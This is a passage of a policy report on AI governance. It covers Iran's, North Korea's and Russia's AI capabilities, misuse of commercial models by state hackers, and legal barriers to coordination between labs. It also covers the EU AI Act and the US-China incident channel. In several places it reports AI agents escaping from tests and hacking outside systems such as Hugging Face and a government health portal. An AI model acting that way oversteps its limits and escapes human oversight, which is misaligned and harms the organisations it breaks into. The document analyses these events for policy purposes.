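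All five Persian models were small, and the test predates the current frontier, so it can't show exactly how far behind Iran is today. But building on Llama is common there. *Matina* (Hosseinbeigi, SeifKashani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Persian model made by training copies of Llama 3.1 in five areas, including cooking, tourism and translation. The model beat those it was compared with, which shows that local tuning can be useful even when it doesn't produce a frontier model.

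Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for smuggled chips, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). Amazon, Google and Microsoft block access to their cloud services from Iran, and power cuts make large data centres hard to run. Officials had spoken of investing $20 billion in AI, but the government had set aside only $115 million.

### North Korea

North Korea showed its first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. An AI institute at Kim Il Sung University developed it with a company that sells smartphones. The chatbot answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English and displays a warning not to ask about politics.

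38 North, an American research group that monitors North Korea, thinks the developers of the Fountain of Wisdom chatbot probably started from a foreign open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*. But Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* says they might have trained their own model or simply connected an existing one to approved documents. No outsider seems to have tested the chatbot, so it can't be reliably compared with frontier models.

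Nothing reliable is known about North Korea's supply of AI chips either. 38 North says the country has no large data centres, which would make it hard to run the most advanced models.

The institute's director, Kim Kwang-hyok, said in July 2025 that North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries to work on AI, according to KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia*. He admitted that sanctions made international cooperation difficult.

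### Why China is a different problem

Agreements with China are mostly about labs that could catch up with American ones. Iran and North Korea have almost no frontier development to slow down. Their governments' AI capabilities depend mainly on the best model they can download, the chips they have to run it, and any closed services they can use under false names.

A North Korean hacker may have much better AI than North Korean researchers could build, because anyone can download open-weight models and the best of them trail closed models by only a few months. An American and Chinese agreement not to publish models with very strong hacking abilities would affect North Korea without its consent. An agreement that only slowed training would leave already published models available.

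Russia is a partial exception because it supplies models as well as using them. Iranian and North Korean developers can download Sber's GigaChat 4, and its smaller version runs on one or two graphics cards. If Sber's models ever became as capable as those American and Chinese labs had agreed not to publish, Sber could undermine the agreement by publishing them.

### What state-linked groups do with AI

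In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China had used OpenAI's models for research, translation, programming and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). The companies found no major new form of attack.

Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini models among the state-backed hackers it tracked. They used Gemini to research defence organisations and software flaws, and to write material for phishing and influence campaigns. Russian groups used it much less, mainly for programming. Google suggested the Russian groups might prefer Russian services or be avoiding Western ones that could monitor them.

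Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict*, which draws on reports by Google, OpenAI and security companies, describes how Iranian groups went on to use American AI models. One group used Gemini to help write malware and invent personas its targets might trust. Another, probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a program for deleting databases in an April 2026 attack on an American vehicle-tracking service. AI-made propaganda also spread widely during the war, although the Iranian state's role in producing the most popular videos is uncertain.

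North Korea stands out for using AI in job fraud. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. Some appeared unable to program or communicate professionally in English without it. Microsoft found North Korean workers using AI to alter photographs on stolen identity documents, and said in June 2025 that it had suspended 3,000 consumer accounts linked to such workers. Tom's Hardware reported that the scheme has earned the North Korean government hundreds of millions of dollars.

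Recorded Future concludes that AI has made Iranian hackers faster without fundamentally changing what they can do. In one campaign that appeared to serve Iranian interests, AI couldn't make up for the attackers' poor understanding of their own software. But Recorded Future's evidence ends in June 2026, four months before the study in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attacked Firefox. Companies also report only the misuse they catch, mostly on their own services, so they probably know least about hackers who use open-weight models.

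### Bars on customers and owners

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in Russia, Iran or North Korea. Country restrictions alone don't stop a company from buying access through a foreign subsidiary, so in September 2025 Anthropic also barred any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its services. This rule would bar a software firm in Dubai that belonged to Sber, even if all the firm's staff and computers were outside Russia.

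Anthropic's main concern was China, but the rule also covers firms under Russian, Iranian or North Korean ownership. Anthropic argued that governments could force companies under their control to hand over data or help intelligence services, and that such companies might use its models to develop competing ones.

The ownership rule doesn't cover a company in which a Russian investor holds a 40 percent stake, unless Anthropic decides that the investor controls the company in some other way. It also doesn't stop a North Korean who uses a stolen American identity. To catch that person, a lab has to check identities properly, look for suspicious patterns of use, and share information with employers and other labs.

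Open weights further limit the effect of access bans. In 2025, Google and the Ukrainian authorities reported that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had used malware against Ukraine that generated some of its commands with one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face, which could in principle have cut them off. If they had run a copy on their own computers, neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba could have stopped them or seen their prompts.

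### International bodies and texts

Russia and Iran take part in several international discussions of AI, and North Korea in a few. None of the arrangements in the table requires a lab to test a model, report an accident or limit its development.

| Body or text | Which of the three take part | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue on AI governance and scientific panel, created in 2025 | All three, as UN members | Discussion between governments and scientific advice |
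| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, 2021 | All three, as UNESCO members | Ethical principles, with periodic reports by governments |
| BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance, July 2025 | Russia and Iran | A central role for the UN, fair access to AI and respect for national sovereignty |
| AI Alliance Network, launched by Russia in December 2024 | Russia | Joint research, discussion of regulation and access to markets |
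| APEC's AI initiative, November 2025 | Russia | Cooperation among Pacific economies |

The AI Alliance Network comes closest to linking developers, because it brings together national AI associations rather than governments. Russia's sovereign wealth fund named associations from Brazil, China, India, South Africa, Serbia and Indonesia among those joining. But the network's announced aims are mostly to help members develop and sell AI, and it has published no binding safety rules.

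APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, doesn't bind its members either (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). At the 2025 summit, Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Russia and Iran might find it easier to join a Chinese-led body than an American one, but the body would have little effect on frontier labs if the United States stayed out. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) reported that President Trump promised at APEC's 2026 summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

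### The Shenzhen meeting

Vladimir Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, as Beijing had announced. Putin said they had discussed the threats that AI could pose, according to Darik's *Путин: Тръмп изглежда искрено ангажиран с край на войната в Украйна*. He gave no details of that discussion.

The joint declaration by Trump, Putin and Xi, which Standart's *Тръмп, Путин и Си с първи думи!* printed in full, covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but doesn't mention AI. Trump said separately that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He didn't say which guardrails, and that conversation didn't include Putin.

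The three leaders didn't agree to meet regularly, although China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that officials would keep coordinating. A week later, Putin said the wider APEC talks were about cooperation in using AI, particularly in social services, according to Prime's *Путин рассказал, что на саммите АТЭС обсуждалось сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026). So the leaders discussed AI, but there is no sign that they agreed to do anything about it.

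### Inclusion

Including Russian labs makes the most sense for sharing warnings about accidents. If one of Sber's AI agents escaped from a test and began attacking foreign networks, American and Chinese companies would need a quick warning, and Sber would need one if theirs did the same. Such a warning needn't reveal how the model works. Sber and Yandex have also signed a voluntary Russian code on AI ethics, so foreign labs could at least discuss its principles with them.

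But foreign labs would have to be careful about sharing ways past a model's safeguards with Sber. The Russian state controls Sber, so they would have to assume that Russian intelligence could see whatever they sent. Russia could also use joint safety work to seek chips or sanctions relief. Trump officials have already suggested that Russia might regain trade if it ends the war in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

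Bringing in Iranian or North Korean labs would achieve much less. They have few advanced models to test and probably few safety findings to share, and the people who misuse AI for their governments mostly work outside these labs. A hotline between governments for serious cyber incidents would be more useful than inviting these labs to join the Frontier Model Forum.

### Denial of access

Denying Iran and North Korea access to foreign technology has probably helped keep them from training large models, along with war, poverty and their own governments' policies. The restrictions make chips expensive, shut developers out of foreign data centres and discourage companies from working with them. Smuggling enough chips to train a frontier model is difficult because so many are needed.

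Access controls are much less effective against misuse, because phishing and fake job applications need very little computing power. Even some military uses need only small chips. In June 2025, Ukrainian specialists found that a Russian drone based on an Iranian design contained an Nvidia module that could identify targets.

Denying access also has drawbacks. It cuts off ordinary Iranian and Russian developers, and it can push their governments closer to other suppliers. Recorded Future expects Iran to turn to China and Russia for AI technology. Labs also lose some information when users switch from closed models to downloaded ones, because they can't see what people do with a downloaded model. A fall in the number of accounts a lab bans therefore doesn't prove that misuse has fallen. This loss of information still isn't a good reason to let known hackers back in.

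### Pressure through China

China has more influence over these countries' access to AI than any other country except perhaps the United States. Its labs publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and its companies sell Iran surveillance equipment. A rule requiring Chinese labs to remove dangerous material from training data before publishing a model would affect every user, including those who give false names. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a lab can do this, although the model remained good at hacking.

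China also has reasons to act. A North Korean group that can steal cryptocurrency with AI could attack Chinese companies too, and Chinese experts have already named misuse by criminals as a subject for talks with the United States. China might agree more readily to a general rule on what labs may publish than to one aimed at its partners.

However, it is unlikely to cut those partners off. China and Russia used trade to support Iran during its war with the United States, according to The Straits Times, and in May 2025 Chinese and Iranian ministers promised to cooperate more closely on AI. Chinese labs also need foreign users, and a demand to police them would look like another American attempt to restrict open models. American labs would have to accept the same rule, because Iran's Dorna2 and Matina were built on Meta's Llama.

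## Which laws prevent labs from coordinating, and which could require it?

Antitrust law is the biggest legal obstacle to American labs slowing down together, because it generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Export controls, sanctions and Chinese secrecy law are bigger obstacles to cooperation across borders. Labs can avoid most of these problems by publishing their safety findings. But to exchange something confidential or hold back products together, they may need a government's permission or a law requiring it.

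### Agreements to slow down

If OpenAI and Google agreed not to release new models before June, customers would wait longer for a better product, and neither company would risk losing them to the other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing, market sharing and plain limits on output as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

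A joint slowdown could count as a limit on output, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for companies considering one. A shared ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI's leaders proposed, could also count because it would limit how good the product can be. The firm thinks a court would treat labs very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable.

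Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected the argument. Labs that defended a slowdown by saying competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

The outcome still isn't certain. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition.

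Much depends on how the labs pause. Felstead assesses the four versions described in *Coordinated Pausing*:

| Version | What happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to stop certain work if one lab's model fails a test | High, because it looks like a limit on output |
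| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, whose findings about one lab can stop the others | Uncertain, though independent tests with fixed criteria would help |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the labs to stop | None for obeying the order |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 look like the first version, which is legally the safest but gives each lab no assurance about what its rivals will do. The contract would provide that assurance, but it carries the most legal risk.

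### Sharing safety findings

If Anthropic found a trick that made models write malware, it could almost certainly warn Google without violating US antitrust law. The warning would make both companies' products safer, and they would still compete on everything else. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

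Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls the 2014 statement a useful model for sharing flaws, incident reports and defences, but not for discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development. So Anthropic could explain to Google how a flaw works, but it should avoid saying that it will delay its next model until June because of it.

In April 2026, reporters asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's cooperation against Chinese copying. He said his team monitored it, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

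### Do labs need an exemption?

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. This goes further than the antitrust waivers Amodei mentioned in his September essay.

Regulators were mostly unenthusiastic. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the labs wanted protection from competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, was more welcoming and offered a meeting to any frontier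 lab with a specific concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further than any of them and called the request a ruse.

These answers are convincing for shared testing and warnings, but less so for a joint slowdown. Kanter's argument depends on the cooperation being legitimate, and the labs don't know whether a slowdown would be.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department respond promptly to requests for business review letters, in which the department says whether it would challenge a company's specific plan. The same expert opposed a general exemption, warning that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

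Companies have less guidance than they did two years ago. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began asking the public about a replacement in early 2026, according to the department's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*. The old guidelines presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent rivals outside the project could do similar research, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains. An AI safety project that every frontier lab joined would not have qualified for that presumption, because no rivals would have remained outside it.

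Guidance also doesn't bind customers, who can sue under the Sherman Act for three times their losses. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI) for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance, and they cite his mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

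The plaintiffs have to prove that the labs made an agreement, which could be difficult because the labs' proposals differed so much. A company may legally copy a rival's decision if it decides to do so independently. The plaintiffs' best evidence is probably a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But that work may have covered only safety research. Whatever the court decides, the case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing pace with rival labs.

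The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects registered joint research projects from triple damages in antitrust suits and requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason. It wouldn't protect a general promise to stop doing research. A law that set the pace of AI development for every lab would solve the problem better than an antitrust exemption, because the companies wouldn't have to negotiate an agreement and couldn't use the talks to divide up the market.

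### Competition law in Europe and China

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. An agreement can escape the ban if it brings progress that consumers share in, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves real competition in place. The companies have to prove that it meets these conditions. Labs could argue that a slowdown benefits consumers by preventing a disaster, but they would need good evidence of the danger.

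The closest European precedent is a case against several German carmakers that worked together on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion in 2021, according to Clubic, although it accepted some of their technical cooperation. AI labs would be in similar legal trouble if they agreed not to exceed a common minimum for safeguards, but jointly promising stronger safeguards would be the opposite of what the carmakers did.

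China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, with exceptions for research and for public interests such as disaster relief. So Alibaba and Moonshot couldn't safely agree to slow down either without government approval.

A slowdown agreed between Anthropic and Moonshot could fall under all three systems, because each applies to foreign agreements that affect its own market. Here too, Moonshot would have a much better defence if Beijing ordered it to slow down under a treaty than if it volunteered. In 2021 an American appeals court threw out a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to coordinate.

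### Export controls on technology and people

American export controls cover technical knowledge as well as chips. If an American engineer explains controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats the conversation as an export to China (a "deemed export"). Published information, published model weights and most basic academic research are exempt.

If Anthropic and Z.ai wanted to design a way for chips to report how much training a lab was doing, their engineers might need to discuss unpublished details of advanced chips, which would require a licence. The Commerce Department also put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it even unpublished technology of low sensitivity. This makes Z.ai, the only one of China's strongest labs to have signed the Seoul commitments, among the hardest for an American lab to work with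 privately.

American export controls on hacking tools exempt technology shared to disclose a software flaw or respond to an attack, so a lab could often warn a Chinese counterpart about how an escaped AI agent had broken into a system.

The Commerce Department slightly relaxed its rules on chip exports to China in January 2026. It now reviews licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of refusing them by default (Federal Register, 2026). An exporter can send China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it sells for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips' performance, and the buyer has to prevent unauthorised customers from using them remotely.

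These conditions show that the government can attach detailed requirements, including outside testing, to something Chinese labs want, although none of them concerns what the buyer's AI can do. The government could in principle also ask buyers to publish a safety policy or report accidents, but Beijing might tell its companies to refuse.

### Renting chips abroad

On November 16, the US Commerce Department closed much of the gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that will give companies from restricted countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

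A data centre can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. It can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

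Most joint safety tests would use too few chips to need a licence. A lab in Singapore could run Kimi K3 with Moonshot's help on 64 chips, less than a tenth of the 750-chip limit. A project to retrain a large model to make it safer might exceed the limit and need a licence. The department reviews applications case by case, and even an approval could come too late after a serious accident.

Other governments may add similar restrictions. In November, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and five other countries signed a declaration with the United States promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA (2026).

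### The order on Anthropic's models

The November rule also removed the Biden administration's unenforced control on the weights of advanced closed models. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with one of Anthropic's in June.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

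This was the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. It called the weakness narrow and said the letter gave no details. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

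A similar order could stop a joint safety project overnight. If Anthropic had been testing Mythos 5 with Britain's AI Security Institute that evening, the British staff would have lost access, and so would any foreign evaluator working at Anthropic's office. The order also shows how strong the government's powers are, because it made a lab withdraw its best models within hours, which no voluntary commitment has done.

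### Sanctions

Sanctions can block cooperation even when the technology isn't sensitive, because they often depend on who receives it. The United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sber in April 2022, and the EU froze its assets that July. American companies may not provide goods or services to a blocked organisation or to companies in which it owns at least a 50% stake. If OpenAI privately helped Sber repair a model's safeguards, that could count as an illegal service even if it was free. A Russian university that isn't on a sanctions list would be easier to work with, but the EU has also restricted the supply of some AI and computing services to Russia.

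American sanctions cover nearly all of Iran, so an American lab generally needs a licence to provide services to anyone there. European labs face narrower rules, but the EU first put Sharif University, the home of Iran's national AI platform, on its sanctions list in 2012.

Of the three countries, only North Korea is subject to a UN restriction on scientific cooperation that also binds China and Russia. A 2016 Security Council resolution suspended most scientific and technical cooperation with people sponsored by the North Korean government. Countries can make exceptions outside the most sensitive fields if they decide the work won't help North Korea's weapons programmes and notify the UN first. A Chinese lab that wanted to train researchers from Kim Il Sung University in AI safety would therefore need its government to approve and report the project.

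Published research is mostly exempt from American sanctions. The law stops the president from using most sanctions to block the exchange of information such as books, articles and films. The Treasury has interpreted this to cover finished works but not help in producing new ones. On that basis, it told the IEEE, an engineers' association, in 2003 that it needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors. The Treasury reversed that decision the next year and later issued a general permission for ordinary academic publishing. So Sber's engineers can read a safety paper that OpenAI publishes, but OpenAI should consult its lawyers before answering their questions about it.

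### Chinese secrecy and data law

Chinese labs face restrictions on what they can send abroad too. Suppose one of Moonshot's agents broke into customers' accounts, and the company wanted to give OpenAI its records of the incident. Several laws could apply:

- **Personal information.** Companies that transfer data on large numbers of people, or sensitive data on smaller numbers, need a security assessment by China's internet regulator. Smaller transfers may need only a standard contract or nothing.
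- **Important data.** The Data Security Law requires an assessment before a company exports data that could affect national security or the economy if it leaked. Since 2024, companies don't have to treat data as important unless the authorities have told them it is.
- **State secrets.** These can include scientific and technical information. A 2024 revision of the law also protects "work secrets", which are official matters that fall short of state secrets but could still cause harm if they got out.
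- **Technology exports.** China requires licences for certain technologies, including some for speech recognition and personalised recommendations.

Moonshot could avoid many of these problems by removing the records and describing only how the agent got in. It would still have to decide whether the description revealed anything secret. If one of the customers was a police force, Moonshot would probably ask the government first, and the warning might then arrive too late to help.

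Chinese law also makes it hard for foreign governments to check up on Chinese labs. A company needs official permission to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. If a European regulator demanded DeepSeek's test records, the company might not be able to hand them over without that permission.

### Common duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to putting the same safety duties on American and Chinese labs. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and publishing a model's weights can count as offering it.

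The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, which is why Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of Amodei's plan was already law in Europe. That's true of testing, but the Act doesn't limit how fast labs can improve their models or require them to give outsiders the kind of access employees have.

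Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese lab was on the list. A lab that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

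The code gives labs five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the lab, and two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure. Labs send these reports to the Commission rather than to each other, and much of the content is confidential. Still, the Commission could be a useful go-between if it learned of similar failures at OpenAI and Alibaba.

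Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they're right, the Act doesn't apply to much of what happens before a model's release, the stage that most worries supporters of pacing.

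The Act will probably be harder to enforce against Chinese labs, which have fewer staff and assets in Europe. Regulators can instead threaten these labs' access to customers. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But people could still download the model's weights. Any lab can avoid the Act by staying out of Europe, although it would give up a large market.

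### Can governments enforce the promises labs have made?

The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers by breaking a promise, even if no law required the company to make it. If OpenAI told customers that outside experts tested every model for hacking ability, but had skipped the tests, the FTC could call that deception. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement about users' privacy.

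Promises about pacing would be harder to enforce. The FTC has to show that a false statement was likely to affect customers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot because its developer promised to pause in an emergency. Companies can also change their policies, as Anthropic did when it announced it would no longer pause alone. A promise that depends on what competitors do is especially hard to break. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking an order or settlement that follows.

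The agency is less willing to bring such cases now. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against the AI writing service Rytr, saying the order burdened innovation. It can act against foreign companies that deceive Americans, so it could in theory ask Z.ai why it hasn't published the safety policy the company promised at Seoul. But it would struggle to prove that American customers had relied on that promise, or to collect money from a company in Beijing.

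California's frontier AI law deals with some of these weaknesses. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety policy and follow it, and the state can penalize violations without proving that a customer was misled. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company that expects investors to value it at around $2 trillion.

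## What can governments and scientists arrange that labs cannot?

A government, unlike a lab, can order every lab in its country to report accidents, and it can assure a rival government that an attack was a mistake. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel on which each would warn the other of a serious AI accident, but it doesn't seem to be working yet. Scientists from the two countries have been meeting unofficially for longer, but the results of their meetings are harder to trace.

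OpenAI's runaway agents show why labs need governments to help convince other countries that an AI incident was not a deliberate attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face, and Australia said that one had also breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence, and an apology from OpenAI would hardly have reassured it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

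### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The delegations did not meet again under Biden. In November 2024, however, the two presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

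The United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American specialists were unsure how useful the new channels would be. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, Chinese commentators were saying Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI.

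On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That probably made an agreement possible, since neither government would have conceded much on chips in a few days.

Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who lead the two countries' trade talks, now also lead the AI dialogue. They held its first session during those September consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Some reports call the November round the first, which seems to be wrong.

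On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meet again by November, and set up a channel for incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the official Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), called it AI.

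Trump's remarks left his negotiators little room to discuss limits. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for closer cooperation. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with that position because it doesn't slow either country's AI development.

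### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have brought the talks much closer to the labs' daily work.

The Shenzhen summit of November 19 produced less than that. When asked what the minimal safeguards he and Xi favoured would involve, Trump said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

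The most specific result came out a day later in a television interview. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firm. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), describes Xi calling on both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military operations.

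TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or check that the other was keeping it. They would have to decide which operations are major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. The understanding would affect labs mainly when they sell models to armed forces, and it wouldn't affect how they train or test models.

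### Does the incident channel work yet?

VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the mechanism was not yet operational and the two governments had mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials.

On November 21 the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 for the next round of the dialogue, and that their teams had been working out the agenda and attendees. Neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, or that the channel has opened since. Trump and Xi should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

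### What the channel would need

The two governments first have to agree on what counts as an incident, and experts have suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

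A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it crossed the Pacific, but probably not Chan's, because it did little economic damage. A low threshold would produce many more warnings, each revealing something about a lab's models, but a high one would leave out near misses, which are often the least damaging way to learn what is about to go badly wrong.

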